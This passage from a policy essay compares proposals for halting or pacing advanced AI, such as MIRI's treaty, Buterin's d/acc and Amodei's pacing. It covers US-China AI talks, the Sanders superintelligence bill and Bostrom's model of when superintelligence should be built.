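The useful measure for defence is how long a new ability takes to spread compared with how long defenders take to repair their systems. IFP predicted in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. If they still can't by spring 2027, defenders have more time than IFP expected, but this helps only if hospitals and power companies have used the extra time to repair their systems.

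The cost of catching violations may be the easiest input to improve, because researchers can measure it without waiting for more powerful AI. IFP suggests a contest in which teams run real workloads on small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for catching others. The results would replace Gan's assumed detection rate and cost with measured ones, at least for declared sites. If inspectors usually found a secret training run within weeks, a pause of several years would be much more believable.

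Slow progress would give MIRI's team more time to negotiate a halt, but it would not weaken their case for one, which depends on the lack of any reliable warning before a dangerous system appears. Evaluators could weaken that case by correctly predicting, before each of several training runs in a row, which dangerous abilities the new model would have.

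## What the proposals would still dispute if they agreed on the facts

Better evidence about the pace of AI would change some of these plans and leave others much as they are. One way to tell which is to ask whether each plan's authors would still recommend it under an assumption taken from another plan.

| Plan | Borrowed assumption | Likely change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's d/acc | Progress is fast and gives little warning | Earlier limits on hardware, still no monopoly | Partly stated |
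| MIRI's treaty | Researchers can solve alignment in a few years | A shorter halt | Partly stated |
| Amodei's pacing | Nobody can build powerful AI safely | Anthropic stops | Stated |
| Plan A | Alignment takes decades | A longer pause, if the deal survives | Inferred from its rule for restarting |
| MAIM | Inspectors can verify a halt | Its main objection to a moratorium disappears | Inferred |
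| MacAskill's coalition | AI speeds up its own improvement only modestly | A weaker case for a joint project | Partly stated |

Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But that promise covers only one company. He also rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, and they still could if Anthropic stopped alone. Someone in his position who stopped believing AI could be built safely would presumably end up asking for a treaty.

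### A defence advocate who expects no warning

Buterin's soft pause depends on a warning, so without one he would need limits on hardware beforehand. He has already moved in that direction by backing slower construction of data centres. He would therefore probably accept the rules in MIRI's treaty for counting and monitoring large clusters, provided armies had to obey them too.

Buterin would probably still refuse to give one project a monopoly. The research bans are harder for him, because once better methods make limits on large clusters useless, governments have to either watch researchers and small clusters or accept that somebody will build the system. He has said he doesn't want to live under a government able to find every small group. Evidence about the speed of progress could force him to choose between these outcomes, but he would still have to judge which is worse.

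Other defence advocates would probably change their positions less. Toner already thinks her adaptation buffers might fail if several threats arrived within a few years, so she might want developers to keep new models private for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections about unfair burdens on companies and bypassed lawmaking would still apply if progress were faster.

### A halt advocate who expects alignment soon

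MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would want at least several years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Leaders could also make progress on these problems a condition for lifting the halt.

Even if the team expected researchers to solve alignment, they would still want to halt now, because an unaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous as before until the solution was found. But the halt would be shorter. Researchers could build up the required record of success while they worked on the problem, and governments could prepare controls on misuse at the same time. If all this took five to ten years, the treaty would last about as long as Plan A's pause or the hardwired one. This is an inference, since the team give no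 timetable for an easy alignment problem.

If alignment were solved, their case for continuing the halt would be much weaker than their case for starting it. They call a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment and AI takeover, but not to the other dangers, which they say humanity can probably survive.

Some supporters of limits would keep them even for aligned systems. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently forbid any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, whether or not it is aligned. OpenAI also wants to limit even perfectly aligned systems, though its limit would rise over time. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Whether machines would obey is a separate question from how far they should surpass people, which OpenAI says society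 has to decide.

### Whether governments would agree

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. The American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither government promised to limit superintelligence in the halt proposals' sense of the word.

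The talks have since become slightly more specific. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

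EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would accept a halt, because he gave up nothing by making it and China, as the trailing country, would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States.

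MIRI's team claim that leaders would find the will to act if they understood the danger. The dialogue resembles the first stage of their gradual route, but it isn't binding, and Trump's position is far from the later stages. The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported that in his speech he described the technology as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. He doesn't accept MIRI's view of the threat, so his refusal doesn't show how a leader who accepted it would act.

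Britain's position is a closer test of the claim. Its AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the letter on 30 November and wants the G20 countries to sign a compact in November 2027 covering human control, transparency and independent verification (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He admits that the world can't wait that long to act, but he did not call for a halt. So a leader can accept much of MIRI's premise about safety and still ask for less. Britain also can't halt frontier AI development by itself, which may explain some of his caution.

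Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted that a moratorium would fail because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Events so far support the prediction more than the reason they gave for it. Trump objects to losing the benefits of AI, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Perfect inspections would not remove either objection. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence might stop valuing the lead, so agreement about the threat could settle part of this dispute.

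Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim is about politics, and it also counts against his own plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposes legal safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump had already written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If Trump's opposition makes a pause infeasible, it also makes mandatory pacing very difficult. Amodei's better argument is that a pause is undesirable, which depends on the threat and on what people would give up by pausing.

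The Sanders bill shows that a halt has some support in Congress, though perhaps not enough to pass. The bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in November and that it also calls for international agreements.

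Sanders argued for it again in the Senate on 2 December. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports him saying that 81% of Americans think Congress does too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of 47 communities voted to pause or limit new data centres. These figures suggest that politicians could gain by supporting stricter rules. But people may oppose a local data centre because of its noise or electricity use, so the votes are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, when the new Congress meets.

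The heads of AI companies were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders unveiled his bill, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Their appeal makes it harder to dismiss the danger as a worry held only by people outside the industry. But it doesn't solve the problem of consent, because the United States can veto any binding Security Council decision.

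Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December. A binding limit, even a modest one such as mandatory reporting of large training runs, would give the halt's supporters better evidence than more statements about human control.

### Liberty under a halt and under a race

MIRI's agreement would give governments new powers over chips, training runs and researchers. The team accept that a government could abuse these powers but argue that the present path is more dangerous, because it could leave a few people in control of an aligned superintelligence. A halt would prevent this and leave time to design institutions that could control such a system.

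The team add that the powers are less new than they look. The US government already controls exports of sensitive technology, restricts publication of some nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. They suggest giving the new powers a narrow scope, requiring transparency and having several countries share control.

A critic can reply that this comparison relies on an assumption the team reject elsewhere. A company's owners can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and the team expect it not to. If a race would produce a superintelligence with a 90% chance of being misaligned, the chance of human tyranny would be at most 10%, because no human would control a misaligned superintelligence. The race would still be terrible, but mostly because of misalignment. MIRI's argument about liberty is strongest for people who think alignment will probably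 work, and they have less reason to want a halt.

The powers needed for a halt would also exist from the first day and might last for decades. At first they would affect few people, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. But inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters unless research were restricted too, and enforcing those restrictions means watching people instead of machines. One of the two governments in charge is already authoritarian, and either could use the treaty as an excuse to monitor its critics.

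OpenAI proposes competition among many companies as another way to limit concentrated power. This would help if several developers stayed close in capability, but not if one of them automated its research and pulled far ahead. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how power is limited.

Some of this dispute is factual. Trials could show how much inspectors need to know about a researcher's work, and the speed of algorithmic progress determines how quickly monitoring would have to spread. An expiry date, with renewal by national legislatures, would reduce the danger of permanent emergency powers, but it would also give each country a regular chance to leave. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to accept a definite loss of privacy to avoid a possible, permanent loss of freedom.

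### How much risk to accept, and what delay costs

MIRI's team consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that societies take strict precautions, for instance in nuclear power, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But a country that gives up a nuclear plant can get electricity from something else, so the comparison works less well if superintelligence offers something that people can't get any other way.

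The philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence could be worth a high risk of catastrophe. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise die and advanced AI might cure ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people who exist now. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, even a 3% chance of success is worth about 42 years.

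Bostrom doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable. The model behind that figure leaves out how the benefits are shared and assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. The figure also depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years to 80, the limit would fall to 50%.

The choice for governments is usually between building now and building later. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe now, $p'$ the risk after a halt, and $d$ the share of people alive today who die while waiting. If the prize is large enough to make the ordinary years lived during the halt unimportant, waiting is better for people alive today when

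$$(1-d)(1-p') > 1-p.$$

About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year halt, and perhaps a quarter during a thirty-year halt. The table uses these figures in the formula, which is simpler than Bostrom's own models of timing.

| Risk if built now | Risk needed after 10 years | Risk needed after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 2% | Waiting is worse even at zero risk |
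| 25% | Below 18% | Waiting only breaks even at zero risk |
| 50% | Below 46% | Below 33% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 50% can support a long halt purely for the sake of people alive today. At 10%, MIRI's figure, a halt of several decades needs another justification, usually the future generations who can never exist if humanity dies out. If they count as much as people alive today, reducing the risk by even one percentage point could justify decades of delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves this view out, but warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that anyone choosing a timeline would have to consider it.

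The harm done by delay also depends on what a halt forbids. If the drug-discovery tools that MIRI's treaty permits cured major diseases, fewer people would die during the halt and there would be less to gain from hurrying.

For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom finds it best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. MIRI's team want to stop development before anyone has such a system, and Gan's model suggests that a pause that starts so late would be easier to break. This part of the disagreement is again about the threat, and better evidence could narrow it.

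Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability. He thinks careful developers can make it very small while they keep building. If he is right, some of the reduction in risk that would justify a halt is possible without one.

The mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's argument for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery leaves out the important fact that a patient can refuse an operation, while a company or government that launches superintelligence takes the risk for everyone. A halt also imposes a choice, because many 80-year-olds would die before a ten-year halt ended, while most 20-year-olds would survive it and could enjoy whatever came next.
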